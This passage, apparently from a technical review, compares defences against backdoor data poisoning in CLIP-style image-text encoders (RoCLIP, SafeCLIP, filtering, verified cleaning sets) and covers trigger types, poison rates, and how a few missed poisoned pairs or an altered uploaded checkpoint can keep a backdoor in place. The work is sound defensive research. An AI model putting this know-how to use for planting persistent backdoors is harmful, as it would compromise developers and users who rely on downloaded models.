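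Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 CLIP model on one million pairs from CC3M and added 150 triggered images. RoCLIP lowered the ASR from 78% to 0%. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6% to 6.63%, a relative loss of 31%, though they describe RoCLIP's zero-shot performance as similar to CLIP's. It also fell on six of the nine other test datasets. Classifiers trained on the RoCLIP encoder's output did better than those trained on CLIP's on nine of the ten datasets, so the loss mainly affects people who need zero-shot classification.

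A smaller test, on 100,000 pairs, separated the two parts of the method.

| Training | ASR | CIFAR-10 accuracy with a trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 42.3% | 62.1% |
| Altered images and captions only | 0.33% | 72.9% |
| Caption pool only | 0.67% | 60.1% |
| Both (RoCLIP) | 0% | 67.1% |

Altering the data was almost as effective against this backdoor as the full method, and it gave a more accurate classifier. However, the trigger was a patch always in the top-left corner, where random cropping would often remove it. The other studies placed the patch randomly, and their combined-objective models learned the backdoor despite training on altered copies. The image-text loss in those models was presumably still computed on the original images, which may be the important difference.

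RoCLIP did stop other triggers at this scale, including one that covers the whole image. It reduced the ASR of Blended from 28% to 0.33%, WaNet from 43.4% to 0.67% and the label-consistent attack from 97.3% to 0%. It made training about 6% longer. Yang and colleagues also tested poison rates of up to 1%, but only for attacks that change the model's answer on one chosen image, so RoCLIP's resistance to backdoors at high poison rates is less certain. They note that longer training makes a model easier to poison, and their runs lasted 24 to 30 passes over the data, compared with 64 in the main CLIP removal experiments.

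### Keeping the self-supervised loss away from false captions

The same three researchers proposed a second method, SafeCLIP, in *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023). SafeCLIP first trains with within-modality losses, which do not use the link between an image and its caption. After a short stage of image-text training at a low learning rate, it measures how similar each image is to its caption. The model then trains on high-similarity pairs with CLIP's loss and on the rest with only the within-modality losses, so it is not trained to match a suspicious image to its caption unless the pair later reaches high similarity.

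*Better Safe than Sorry* reports that SafeCLIP lowered the attack success rate of various backdoor attacks from as much as 100% to 0% without harming CLIP's performance. SafeCLIP uses the same kind of self-supervised loss that made backdoors harder to remove in the experiments of Verma and colleagues. In those experiments, the model trained on the false captions at the same time, whereas SafeCLIP is designed to keep them out of training. The effect of a self-supervised loss on backdoor risk may therefore depend a good deal on which examples are used for the loss that matches images to captions.

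If SafeCLIP missed enough poisoned pairs for a backdoor to form, that backdoor might be as hard to remove as one from the combined objective. This is worth testing before relying on the method, since a defence that usually prevents backdoors could make the remaining ones harder to remove.

Mu and colleagues also tried computing the image-text loss on 15 million pairs and the self-supervised loss on a separate 15 million images. Zero-shot accuracy was 42.7%, almost the same as the 42.8% from using one set of images for both. A developer could therefore keep the accuracy gain while computing the self-supervised loss only on images from a trusted source, which would need no captions. The encoder would then never learn to match a triggered image with its altered copy. If that matching is what makes the backdoor persistent, using separate images should help. Mu and colleagues did not train on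 poisoned data, so this remains a guess, but it would be easy to test in any future experiment.

They also tried training the image encoder with the self-supervised loss first and then switching to CLIP's loss. This reached 41.1%, 3.5 points more than CLIP alone. The self-supervised loss would then not be in use while the model learns the backdoor from the false captions, but CleanCLIP's self-supervised task would no longer be new to the encoder.

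### Comparing the alternatives

| Option | Cost | Evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss alone | Zero to about six points of accuracy | Easier removal in all five CLIP comparisons | Size of the benefit with a ViT or newer removal methods |
| Filtering the data | 15 minutes on four GPUs for a set the size of CC3M, given a CLIP model to compute embeddings | Detects several known attacks | Poison that the filter misses |
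| RoCLIP | 6% more training time and lower zero-shot accuracy | Near-zero ASR for four triggers on small datasets | Larger datasets and longer training |
| SafeCLIP | Additional warm-up training and filtering | Reported ASR of 0% | Whether any backdoor that forms is hard to remove |
| Verified cleaning set | Checking about 100,000 pairs | CleanCLIP depends on it | Whether the checks catch every poisoned pair |
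| A different removal method | Separate tuning for each model | Lower ASR than CleanCLIP on contrastive-only models | No tests with the combined objective |

Filtering seems the best first step, because it takes little compute and does not restrict the choice of objective. It also leaves fewer poisoned pairs for any later defence to handle. Verma and colleagues doubt that detection alone is enough, since a very small share of poisoned data can implant a backdoor.

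A verified cleaning set is useful whichever objective the developer chooses, but it is hard to obtain. A random sample of 100,000 pairs from a dataset with a 0.05% poison rate contains about 50 poisoned pairs. A filter that catches 90% of them leaves five, which is enough to spoil the cleaning. The filter would have to catch about 99.9% to have a 95% chance of leaving none. The problem is smaller if the attacker has poisoned a fixed number of examples in a very large dataset. With 1,500 poisoned pairs among 400 million, an unfiltered sample of 100,000 would contain none about 69% of the time. Photographs from a source that the attacker could not reach would be safer still, provided they resemble the pretraining data closely enough to preserve accuracy.

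### What do recent encoders use?

*SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a prominent encoder trained with SigLIP's image-text loss and a captioning loss. The last 20% of training adds masked prediction and self-distillation, in which a network learns to match the output of another version of itself. *SigLIP 2* justifies the added losses by their effect on performance. Captioning helps the encoder read text in images and locate objects, while the later losses improve its features for classification, retrieval, and tasks that need detail about each part of an image. The later losses are added near the end to save computation and memory.

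That staged recipe could also help with security. A developer who keeps the checkpoint from just before the last stage and later discovers a backdoor could clean that checkpoint and repeat the remaining 20% of training on filtered data. The checkpoint would have been trained without the within-image losses, which may make it easier to clean. But self-distillation and masked prediction differ from the loss that Verma and colleagues tested, and their effect on persistence in an image-text model is unknown.

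*Perception Encoder* (2025), from Meta, reports that contrastive image-text training alone can produce strong features for classification, captioning and locating objects, given a carefully tuned recipe and enough scale. Meta then refined the model with video data. The result suggests that a large developer who follows the recommendation to leave out a self-supervised loss may not lose much accuracy. The best features were in the network's intermediate layers, so anyone testing such a model for backdoors should test the layer they plan to use as well as the final output.

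Researchers are still developing mixed objectives. *FuseLIP* (2025), for instance, trains a single encoder on images and text with both a contrastive loss and a masked prediction loss. A rule that only distinguishes CLIP's loss from CLIP's loss plus self-supervision would not cover many of the choices developers now face.

### Choosing a model to download

Someone who downloads a model usually can't filter its pretraining data or afford to retrain it, but they can choose one whose developer used only an image-text contrastive loss. This offers limited protection, because an attacker can alter such a model before uploading it and use whichever loss makes the backdoor most persistent. In the experiment that started from a public checkpoint, the loss used while the backdoor formed affected how hard it was to remove. The stated pretraining objective is therefore informative only if the user can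 confirm that the file came from the original developer unchanged.

A user who continues training the model on unchecked web data does choose an objective, and the recommendation to leave out the added loss is fairly strong here. The added loss brought no measured benefit in that same experiment. The copy trained with the combined objective was half a point less accurate than the other before cleaning, and cleaning lowered its accuracy by about twice as much.

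For a user who has labelled images and needs a classifier for one task, a contrastive-only encoder from a trusted source seems the safer choice. The loss in accuracy would be small, since SLIP was only one or two points better than CLIP after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also removed backdoors from Bansal and colleagues' contrastive-only CLIP models, but nobody seems to have shown that it works on models trained with a combined objective.
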